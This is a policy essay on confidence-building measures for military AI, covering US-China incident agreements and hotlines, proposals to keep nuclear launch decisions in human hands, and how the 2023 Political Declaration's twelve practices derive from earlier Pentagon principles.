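A hotline helps most when sending a false message on it would harm the sender. Sterbenz's *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* argues that, for threats in general, the signal must harm a bluffing state enough that it would rather not send it, even if others would believe it. In a 2023 brief, CSET applied this idea of costly signals to AI and included public commitments, which "tie hands" because leaders face consequences for breaking them. The "shoot second" declaration is one such commitment. The brief also warns that openness can conflict with security. This applies to fault data, since the records that clear a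 government of blame may also reveal how to defeat its drones.

Speed still matters, because even the best evidence can't prevent retaliation if it arrives too late. A hotline staffed by people gives the system's owner a chance to tell the victim that a recall is under way before the victim sees it. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to form in September 2026, which Lonergan discusses, would need both speed and evidence.

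### What the United States and China have done with such agreements

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to need an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, already have agreements about ships and aircraft. Under the 1998 agreement between the U.S. Department of Defense and China's defence ministry, usually called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, delegations meet every year, set up working groups and can hold special meetings if both sides agree. The agreement contains no rules of behaviour and no hotline. The details of the talks stay private, and either side can leave with three months' notice.

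In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. Michael Green, who worked on Asia at the White House then, told The Christian Science Monitor for *US-China conundrum* that President Bush tried twelve times to reach his counterpart, Jiang Zemin, and failed.

China and the United States agreed on rules of behaviour for military encounters in 2014. China had long opposed a US-Soviet style of agreement because it implied that the two countries were adversaries, as U.S. Indo-Pacific Command noted at the time. After a Chinese fighter made a dangerous pass at an American aircraft that August, the Obama administration pushed harder for rules, and Presidents Obama and Xi announced them in November. The preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) bases the rules on texts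 both countries had already accepted, including the collision regulations and a code for unplanned encounters that Pacific navies had adopted. MarineLink reported that a September 2015 supplement covered matters such as radio frequencies for distress calls, and that a separate agreement set rules for using a military crisis hotline.

The encounters continued. That same September, the crew of an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane called a Chinese intercept "unsafe", although a Pentagon spokesman said nothing indicated a near-collision, according to The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015). Shugart writes that Chinese warships have since risked collision with American ships several times, violating the regulations that the 2014 memorandum reaffirmed. He adds that a broken agreement can make things worse, because the other side may feel entitled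 to retaliate. The rules may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many close calls there would have been without them, but they clearly did not end deliberate harassment.

The balloon of February 2023 tested the communication channels. On 2 February the Pentagon said it had "very high confidence" that a high-altitude balloon over the United States was Chinese and was collecting information from sensitive sites. Beijing replied the next day that it was a civilian airship, used mainly for meteorological research, that had "deviated far from its planned course" (Michigan Public, 2023). An American fighter shot it down on 4 February. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined, according to the South China Morning Post. Five days later the Chinese defence ministry said that shooting down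 the airship "did not create the due atmosphere" for a conversation (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*).

Beijing's statement was close to the bare denial in the example, and Washington gave it little weight. Yet part of it was probably true. Seven months later, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, told CBS News for *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* that the balloon had collected no intelligence over the United States, and that one leading theory was that the wind had blown it off a course towards Hawaii. He still called it a spy balloon, but American experts had learned from the wreckage that its sensors were never switched on over the continental United States. China could presumably have supplied flight data much earlier, but the data might also have exposed what the balloon was for. A government with an innocent explanation for an incident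 may have something else to hide, and it will then issue a bare denial even when releasing evidence would have helped.

American analysts give several reasons for the refusals. Green says the Chinese military has never been interested in these channels and doesn't want to make it easier for the United States to fly patrols over the South China Sea. Victor Cha of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Christian Science Monitor that Chinese officers are afraid to take bad news to their superiors. Shugart thinks Beijing treats military links as a reward for good behaviour, which fits the ministry's remark about atmosphere. If he is right, Beijing will not answer the line during the crises it was set up for.

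The lower-level talks have lasted longer. According to Nghien Cuu Bien Dong, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea, meetings under the 1998 agreement stopped after December 2021 and resumed in April 2024, and they went ahead later that year even though China refused a defence ministers' meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* reports that a working group met in Hawaii in late May 2026 and reviewed how the two sides were carrying out the 2014 rules. At the meeting, China restated its objection to close reconnaissance and to patrols in the name of freedom of navigation.

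### Zhou Bo's case, and starting from what exists

Some Chinese officers have argued for more measures of this kind. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called in the New York Times for confidence-building measures between Washington and Beijing that would extend to military AI. He pointed to the Incidents at Sea Agreement and wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had avoided war "thanks to a few modest agreements and well-established hotlines" (quoted in China Focus, *China and the US*, 2020). Horowitz and Scharre took the article as a sign that at least part of the Chinese military was interested. China Focus assumed that a serving officer could not have published it without the defence ministry's permission.

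In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015), Zhou called the 2014 memorandum the first confidence-building measures the two militaries had concluded. Since retiring to Tsinghua University, he has argued in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that the risk of war falls as the list of measures grows. Another officer, Ge Jun, also drew on the Cold War in a Chinese military journal and stressed private channels.

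But Zhou's 2020 article also blamed American freedom-of-navigation patrols for raising the risk of incidents. A reply in The Diplomat said that stopping them would undermine the regional order. This differs from 1972, when the American and Soviet navies mostly met in waters that neither claimed, so rules for meeting safely conceded nothing. In the South China Sea, a rule for how an American drone should pass a Chinese one implies that the American drone is allowed to be there. When Zhou again proposed a US-Soviet-style mechanism, a former Pentagon official who had managed military relations with China doubted the comparison because of the level of tension, according to the South China Morning Post's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?*.

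Shugart avoids reopening that argument as far as possible. He would amend the existing US-China agreements to cover uncrewed systems, and have the United States adopt the principles alone if China refuses. He also tested possible measures in a tabletop crisis exercise. According to a War on the Rocks article, such exercises suggest that the measures may fail in a full-blown crisis, but that uncrewed systems might then help preserve stability. The Black Sea collision illustrates one possible reason, since Washington lost an aircraft but had no dead crew to avenge.

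Few people had worked on these questions. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, describes a workshop in Washington that included a scenario exercise. One participant guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000 for the project.

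## Proposals to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands

Horowitz and Scharre ended their 2021 list with two measures for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would promise that only humans will make launch decisions, and they would agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. The United States, Britain and France wrote a version of the first measure into official documents in 2022, months before the Declaration, but the second has had much less success.

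### Where machines already work

Nuclear command and control is the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold a nuclear strike. Computers have been part of it since the 1960s, mostly running fixed if-then rules and not machine learning. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe automation at many points, which fall into five groups:

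- early warning, where software turns satellite and radar signals into an alarm;
- advice to leaders, such as a computer's estimate of how close an enemy is to decisive superiority;
- transmission of orders, which the US Strategic Air Command automated in 1968 so that a launch message, once a person had started it, would still go out if an attack destroyed the command centres;
- delivery, since a ballistic missile steers itself to its target after launch;
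- the launch decision itself.

A promise that humans will decide on launch does not cover other parts of the process, such as early warning. In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, thought there was a fifty-fifty chance that the attack was real, but he reported a malfunction. If he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders might have ordered retaliation. That would have been consistent with the promise, because humans would have made the decision.

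Advice can also mislead leaders more slowly. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer program called VRYAN to tell the leadership when it would need to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send reports that matched what their leaders already feared, so the program's numbers reflected those fears. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that Soviet leaders, many of whom had trained as engineers, may have found the numbers especially convincing. In 1983 Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO command exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a real attack.

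Automation after the launch decision also matters. Russia and the United States stopped aiming their missiles at each other after the Cold War, but each could reportedly retarget its whole arsenal in ten seconds. Russian missiles launched without a flight plan reportedly went back to their wartime targets by default, so an accidental or unauthorised launch could start a nuclear war.

### False alarms, missing data and trust

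The simplest argument for a human-control pledge is that it stops a faulty machine from starting a nuclear war by itself. Someone like Petrov can doubt an alarm for reasons nobody wrote into the software.

Military data for machine learning is scarcest for nuclear warning systems. No dataset of real nuclear attacks exists to train them on, so developers would have to use simulations. More capable models don't solve this problem, because there is still no real attack data to test them against.

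The rarity of attacks also makes it hard to know how far to believe an alarm. Let *r* be the chance of a real attack on a given night, *d* the chance that the system would detect it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a night without an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is

*rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given night is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one night in 100,000. An alarm then has about a 9 per cent chance of being real. To reach Petrov's fifty-fifty odds, false alarms would have to be about as rare as attacks, and no military could confirm that they were. Ten years without a false alarm, or about 3,650 nights, would establish with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,200. At that rate, an alarm has roughly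 one chance in 800 of being real. An attack is much more likely in a crisis, so the same alarm is more likely to be real, but the system has hardly any record in crises. Horowitz and colleagues worried that years of good performance in peacetime would lull leaders into trusting it.

People tend to trust machines that are usually right. In flight-simulator experiments, participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed problems that the aid didn't point out, and followed its advice even when their training contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It played a part when Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The crews had the final say on firing both times, but Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

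The Patriot case supports the argument for the pledge by showing why a machine's judgement needs checking, but weakens it by showing that a human with formal authority may not check it. Horowitz and colleagues therefore called a human in the loop no panacea and put more weight on training and design. For example, Petrov's screen could have reported a "flash", which is what the satellite had measured, and left him to work out whether it was a missile. That would have taken him longer, and a launch pledge would not require such a design.

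Keeping AI out of the whole process would have drawbacks, because software that detects a launch sooner, or compares several sensors to rule out a false signal, gives leaders more time to think. This is a good reason to limit the pledge to the launch decision, although that limit leaves the Petrov problem unsolved.

### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

The Soviet Union reportedly came close to automatic retaliation with a system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, commanders would have switched it on in a crisis, and light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would have monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system would have checked its communications with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, between 15 minutes and an hour, it would have passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground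 bunker. The officers were to fire rockets that would radio launch codes to missile silos as they flew over the country. Accounts differ on the details, and some former officials maintain that the Soviet Union never put such a system into service.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. The former officers explain that it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who would be under less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths.

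This reasoning can be put as a comparison between launching at once and waiting. Let *p* be the chance that a warning is real, and *s* the chance that the country could still retaliate if its leaders waited and the attack landed. Let *V* be the value they place on retaliating and *C* the harm from launching at a false alarm. Launching at once looks better to them if

*p* × (1 − *s*) × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

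Perimeter was a way to raise *s*. If *s* is near zero, a fairly doubtful warning may be enough for leaders to launch. As *s* approaches one, the left side approaches zero and they can wait.

CNAS accepted that the pledge has a real drawback. A state that gives up automatic retaliation and has no other way to be sure of striking back may be more tempted to strike first or to launch on a false alarm. Submarines and mobile missiles that can survive an attack also make a state more certain of striking back, without giving sensors a role in the decision, so the drawback matters most for states whose forces are vulnerable. Automatic retaliation also brings a new risk, since a misread explosion combined with a broken communications link could trigger it.

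A state might also want to announce such a system to convince an enemy that retaliation was certain, but it is hard to prove what software will do. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which a driver gains an advantage by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. Automating retaliation without being able to prove it is like removing the wheel but keeping it in the car, where the other driver cannot see that it is gone.

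Analysts disagree about whether autocrats would be drawn to automation. Horowitz has argued that rulers who fear disobedience or a coup may want fewer people between themselves and a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues instead that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to hand over big decisions. It cites China, where only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. Both could be right, since a ruler who would never let a machine decide might still welcome one that carried out his orders without officers who could refuse. He could automate that step and still truthfully promise that a human decides on launch.

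### What a false promise would cost

No government can inspect another's command software, so a state could sign the pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches and then break it. CNAS replied that such violations would do little harm to honest signatories, since most states would presumably sign only if they already meant to keep humans in control. The United States wants human control for its own reasons and would keep it whatever Russia did.

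That makes the pledge safer than the testing proposals, where an honest country might slow its own programme because it believed a rival's false promise. A false pledge could still do some harm. If Washington believed that Russia had no automatic launch system, it might take risks with Russian command posts in a conventional war that it would otherwise avoid. But even without the pledge, Washington couldn't rule out a secret system.

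If the pledge only records what its signatories already do, it is less clear what they gain from it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, gives one answer. States would have less reason to build dangerous launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. The commission called this a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but it described an assurance game, like the race to skip tests between militaries that only fear falling behind.

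States may not be in that game either. According to the 2019 paper, a state automates because it fears that it could not retaliate after a first strike. A rival's promise to keep its own launch decisions in human hands does little to relieve that fear, since a first strike ordered by a human is just as destructive. The commission hoped that an American statement would calm rivals who feared an AI-enabled surprise attack, but it accepted that Russia and China might not share American concerns.

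Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also considers international limits on AI hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risk by limiting themselves.

### Bombers and submarines without crews

The second CNAS proposal was to ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed launch platforms that return after a mission, such as bombers and submarines. Missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which have never had crews, would stay legal. CNAS knew of no state that had put nuclear weapons on an uncrewed platform, so a ban would not require any state to give up existing weapons. Governments could reverse the ban if the technology became safe.

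The argument for banning nuclear-armed drones is that a crew on board can still intervene if a hacker takes over the communications link or the software fails. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone crashed in Iran, which got hold of its technology. If a nuclear-armed drone had crashed there, Iran might have got a warhead.

The main attraction of uncrewed nuclear bombers is endurance. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. A country afraid of losing its bombers on the ground might want to keep some in the air for days. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. American officers were less enthusiastic. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said of the new B-21 bomber that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

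A ban on recoverable platforms would seem to miss Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a large warhead, because it travels one way. Yet it could spend days under way. At its reported speed of 70 knots, it would take about 41 hours to travel from the Denmark Strait to New York. Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that Russia might be negotiating an end to a war during those hours, unable to recall the weapon.

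### From a general's remark to official policy

In September 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said he wanted AI throughout the department but was hesitant about using it in nuclear command and control. He rejected an American "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership, and called launch "the ultimate human decision". CNAS cited his position as an example of the limits that nuclear powers could set, though it acknowledged that officers may hold such views for bureaucratic reasons.

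In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans may authorise nuclear use, include this in the next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), and press Russia and China for the same commitment. Arms control experts had urged the commission to insist on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*. In a footnote, the commission endorsed using AI elsewhere in the nuclear system, for early warning and for checking one sensor against others.

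In its June 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and later pledges. France, the United Kingdom and the United States followed with a joint paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), dated 29 July. They promised "human control and involvement" for all actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They called this long-standing policy and did not mention AI.

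The Pentagon published its Nuclear Posture Review on 27 October 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. It kept the phrase about informing and executing, but now promised a human "in the loop" and specified that the decisions were the President's, "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". Adding termination was useful because a war is also hard to end if people cannot stop the automated systems.

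One way to compare the texts is to ask whether Perimeter, as former Soviet officers described it, would have complied with them.

| Text | What it requires | Would Perimeter comply? |
|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Only humans authorise nuclear use | Yes, because the duty officers were human |
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Human political control at all times | No, because it was built for when political leaders were dead |
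| Three-government paper, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in critical actions, including those that inform a decision | Probably not, because sensors alone would have triggered the transfer of authority |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for critical actions that inform or execute the President's decisions | Unclear, because it assumes that the President decides |

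The word "informing" makes the two later texts much broader than the commission's. Read literally, it covers early warning and advice to leaders. How much it covers depends on which actions count as "critical", which the governments didn't specify. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) reports that states still have not defined which actions must stay under human control. The phrase "in the loop" is similarly unclear. The Pentagon's 2012 definition refers to a person selecting and authorising targets, which has no obvious meaning for a satellite warning.

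SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) nevertheless interprets the three-government paper as implying some self-restraint over AI in nuclear command and control. It also points to a second commitment, to procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. That commitment may be more relevant to Petrov's situation than the one on human control, because the danger there came partly from haste.

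Eight days after the Nuclear Posture Review appeared, *Mending the "Broken Arrow"* (Kahn, 2022) proposed a joint declaration by all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have added Russia and China. The declaration would require final human confirmation of any launch and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms. Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that this would involve no concessions, because human control had been standard practice for decades and no country yet used machine learning in early warning or command and control. She thought a treaty unlikely during the war in Ukraine, and she wanted a text that governments could revise as the technology changed. A confirmation rule might exclude little, however, since she notes that even under Perimeter the junior officers still had to decide whether to launch.

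The United States included a clause on nuclear weapons in the February 2023 text of the Declaration but dropped it from the November text. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and by early 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers, India and Pakistan had all endorsed the principle in some form. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put it into practice as of July 2026.

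### Horowitz's reassessment

Horowitz returned to the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), after serving as a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024. He found plausible arguments on both sides. Early-warning algorithms could produce false alarms or be hacked, and AI-enabled tracking of submarines and mobile missiles could make states fear for their ability to retaliate. On the other hand, militaries want systems that work, and leaders don't like to lose control of escalation. He concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

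His new suggestion is that both sides may be right at different times. People may overestimate a new technology and stop checking it. After some accidents they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. With experience, expectations come to match performance. In early warning, too much trust could mean believing a false alarm, and too little could mean ignoring software that would have exposed one. He thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous.

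The model is hard to test because it has no dates or measurements to identify which period a given military is in, and Horowitz himself calls it notional. He also claims, as in the 2019 paper, that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI dangerously in its nuclear forces. This claim is easier to check. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted. Pakistan has urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse human control, but that statement doesn't show what it would do if it feared losing its arsenal.

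Horowitz still favours a pledge to keep launch decisions in human hands, though he concedes that the states with the most reason to automate may refuse to sign. A country could keep the pledge, he writes, and still use AI to recognise missile launches. He therefore also wants warning officers to receive training on where their algorithms fail. His research with Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI tended to be overconfident in it.

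## From proposals to the February 2023 Declaration

The US State Department published the first text of the Declaration on 16 February 2023. Much of it follows, almost word for word, principles that the Pentagon had adopted for its own use of AI before Michael Horowitz and Scharre published their list of proposals. Horowitz had been running a policy office in the Pentagon for ten months when the Declaration came out, but the similarity to the earlier principles is a reason to doubt that it grew out of his proposals.

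### What the Pentagon had already written

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. CNAS printed them in an appendix to its 2021 report. In outline, they are:

- responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for the systems they develop and use;
- equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias;
- traceable: staff understand how a system works and can audit its data and design;
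- reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life;
- governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and the department can switch it off if it misbehaves.

A May 2021 memorandum and a longer June 2022 plan, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, set out how to put the principles into practice. The plan was meant to keep development moving as well as to make it careful. It defined "appropriate care" as considering and reducing risks from the start of a project while still developing AI "at the pace the Department needs". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) quotes this passage. Shawn Steene, who advised the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks,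 a law professor advising the US Army, did not.

The third document was Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon reissued on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the Declaration. It aims to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. The directive bans no weapon, but several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category, such as defending a base against many missiles at once. Horowitz explained the revision a year later at a public event, transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said that people outside the Pentagon suspected it of building killer robots in the basement, while some people inside thought the directive banned autonomous weapons.

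American allies had been writing similar documents. NATO's October 2021 principles closely resemble the Pentagon's, and France, Australia and Britain published their own texts between 2019 and 2022, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Those governments could endorse a similar American text without changing much of their own policy.

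### Careers in both directions

Horowitz published four pieces on confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020 and 2021, three of them with Lauren Kahn, while he was at Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. According to his CV, the University of Pennsylvania's *Michael Horowitz* (2024), he served at the Pentagon from April 2022 to August 2024. He joined as director of the new Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and became deputy assistant secretary after the Pentagon merged it with an older office that worked on force planning, according to the university's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023).

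Horowitz still held the first title six days after the Declaration's launch, when he discussed the revised directive at an event described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Under Control* (2023). So when the State Department published the February text, he headed the office responsible for Pentagon policy on AI and autonomy, hypersonic weapons, directed energy and biotechnology. Although his part in revising the directive is well documented, his part in writing the Declaration is not.

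Kahn seems to have arrived at the Pentagon later. She was at the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2022, when she proposed a joint nuclear declaration, and then moved to CSET. An undated CSET biography, *Lauren Kahn*, describes her as on loan to Horowitz's office. It uses the office's name from after the merger, which followed the February text. A later biography on LLRX, a legal research site, credits her with extensive Pentagon work on national and international norms for AI, which may have included the November text. Neither biography shows her there in time for the February text.

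Scharre had moved the other way, from the Pentagon to CNAS. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense under Presidents Bush and Obama, where he led the group that drafted the original Directive 3000.09. Horowitz had also worked in the Pentagon's policy office before he wrote his proposals. The CNAS list may therefore resemble Pentagon policy partly because both men had already worked on that policy.

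### The summit in The Hague

The Dutch government announced the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) at the UN General Assembly in 2022. It then consulted governments region by region and held talks with industry, Just Security reports. South Korea co-organised the summit, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) reports that about 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The summit was mostly public panels, but on the second day government representatives, many of them ministers, met in private.

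Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, reminded the ministers that in 1995 states had banned blinding laser weapons before any army deployed them. "Today we stand at a similar moment in time", he told them (Hoekstra, 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*). His example was an arms control ban, but neither of the summit's two documents banned anything.

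Fifty-seven governments, including the United States, China, France and Britain, agreed on the first document, the summit's Call to Action. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes the document's main passages. The governments promised that humans would remain responsible for decisions made with AI. They accepted that adopting AI too late could put a military at a disadvantage and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause accidental harm. They also wanted to share more of what they had learned about reducing risks, and invited states to write national strategies.

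Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, announced the second document, the Declaration, on 16 February. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms", she told the summit, according to Reuters (2023). She described the American approach as "responsible speed". Horowitz had used the same phrase in May 2022, a month into his Pentagon job, in an interview with Breaking Defense (2022).

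Depp (2023) points out in *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* that the United States was the Declaration's only signatory that day, although Washington had presented it as a way to build consensus. The Call to Action was much narrower, which probably made it easier to join. China joined it twelve days after refusing the Pentagon's call about the balloon.

### The twelve practices

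The February 2023 text of the State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* opens with a general paragraph that commits endorsing states to a "responsible human chain of command and control" and to minimising unintended bias and accidents. It then lists twelve practices that states "should" follow, none of them legally binding. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reprints them in full. The practices apply to "military AI capabilities", which Steene and Jenks take to include payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons. Their commentary covers the November text, but most of the clauses discussed here changed little between the two versions.

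Two of the twelve practices concern a military's general rules. States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that their use of military AI complies with international law, especially the law governing armed conflict. Steene and Jenks add that training in that law or a system for reporting violations could also count. States should also "adopt, publish, and implement" principles for the responsible use of AI. This is the only practice that calls for a state to publish anything. A foreign government could read the principles but would not learn whether anyone followed them.

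**Nuclear weapons.** States should keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Depp finds a near match with the US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but the clause is closer to the paper that the United States, Britain and France wrote in July 2022. Like that paper, it leaves out decisions to stop using nuclear weapons and does not define which actions are critical. The American Journal of International Law article calls the clause the Declaration's "one significant innovation". All three governments had already made the promise for themselves, but proposing it to every state was new.

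Three practices cover the people who oversee and operate the systems. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", including weapons. The directive's two rounds of approval are an example, but the clause could also cover software that recommends targets to a human. Relevant staff should exercise care, with "appropriate levels of human judgment". Each state decides what is appropriate, and for some weapons it might decide that very little judgment is needed at the moment of firing. People who use a system or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits. This practice is the most relevant to the problem of the Patriot crews who trusted their system too much in 2003.

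**Engineering.** The largest group, five practices, deals with how militaries build and test AI systems:

- *Bias.* Militaries should take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Steene and Jenks explain the word "unintended" with software that screens soldiers for promotion. An army short of air defence officers might deliberately design it to favour them.
- *Auditing.* Developers should use data, methods and documentation that others can audit. After an incident, such records would help a government find out why a drone had opened fire. The practice does not require it to share the answer with the country whose ship was hit.
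- *Defined uses.* Each system should have explicit uses and a design that suits them. This makes testing possible, because testers need to know what the system is for. If a military took software built to spot tanks in open desert and used it in a city, its earlier test results would tell commanders little.
- *Testing.* Militaries should test the safety, security and effectiveness of a system throughout its life, and monitor any system that keeps learning to make sure that its safety features still work. Steene and Jenks think that the rigour of the tests should depend on how serious a failure would be.
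- *Safeguards.* Systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or shut down if they behave in unintended ways. Steene and Jenks compare this with the self-destruct systems on space rockets, which can react faster than a human controller. A drone that has lost contact with its operators would need a safeguard of that kind on board.

The Declaration's last practice is to keep discussing how to carry out the others, including when states export military AI. This practice set no date for talks and created no organisation. MeriTalk reported that states endorsing the Declaration would also commit publicly to the practices and promote them abroad.

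### What survived from the proposals

The table compares the main proposals from 2018 to 2022 with the February text. The proposals come from CNAS unless the first column names someone else. "Weakened" means that the text has a related provision that does less than the proposal.

| Proposal | What the February text contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written code of conduct or statement of principles | Twelve non-binding practices | Adopted, in the looser form |
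| Public commitment to rigorous testing | Testing throughout a system's life | Adopted |
| Publishing test procedures | Publishing principles only | Weakened |
| Common international testing standards | None, so each state sets its own | Absent |
| Joint civilian research on AI safety (Imbrie and Kania, CNAS) | Nothing | Absent |
| Talks between rival militaries | Continued discussions, with no special provision for rivals | Weakened |
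| Automated tripwires against escalation (National Security Commission on AI) | Detecting unintended consequences and shutting systems down | Weakened |
| Agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | Nothing | Absent |
| Hotline for such incidents | Nothing | Absent |
| Marking systems to show their autonomy | Nothing | Absent |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Nothing | Absent |
| Public promise that autonomous systems will not fire first | Nothing | Absent |
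| Human control over nuclear launch | Human control over critical actions, including those that inform a decision | Adopted, in broader words |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines | Nothing specific | Absent |

The February text also includes legal review, but CNAS had mentioned it only as something the United States already did and urged others to do.

The Declaration includes none of the proposals for handling encounters between two countries' autonomous systems, although these were the most like the Incidents at Sea Agreement. If drones from two endorsing states met over a disputed reef, the Declaration would give the two sides no rules on how close to fly, what signal to give or whom to call afterwards. Its practices on testing and shutdown might make a malfunction less likely, but they would not help the other side find out whether one had happened.

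The Declaration's form explains some of these gaps. A government can adopt the twelve practices on its own, but a hotline requires another government to take part. The United States published the Declaration without a partner or rival and opened it to any state. Some of the missing measures needed no partner, though. The United States could have promised that its autonomous craft would not fire first, an option Horowitz and Scharre had described as unilateral.

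Whether the Declaration still counts as a confidence-building measure depends on how much openness the term requires. Horowitz, back at the university, counts it as one in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and credits it with starting to create shared norms. In Desjardins's four-part scheme, it would fall under information-sharing and communication, since it has no inspections, rules for encounters or limits on military readiness. Even the information-sharing is modest, because the practices require states to publish their principles but not evidence that they follow them. CNAS had warned that such statements are unconvincing if the state's conduct plainly contradicts them.

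### Where the text came from

The simplest and best-supported explanation is that the United States offered other countries its own policy. Seven of the twelve practices correspond to the five principles of 2020. The clause on bias repeats the phrase about taking "deliberate steps" to minimise it, and the clause on shutting systems down is almost identical to the "governable" principle. The senior oversight clause resembles the directive, and the nuclear clause comes from the 2022 documents. Legal reviews and published principles were already American practice. Only the promise of further talks has no obvious source in American rules.

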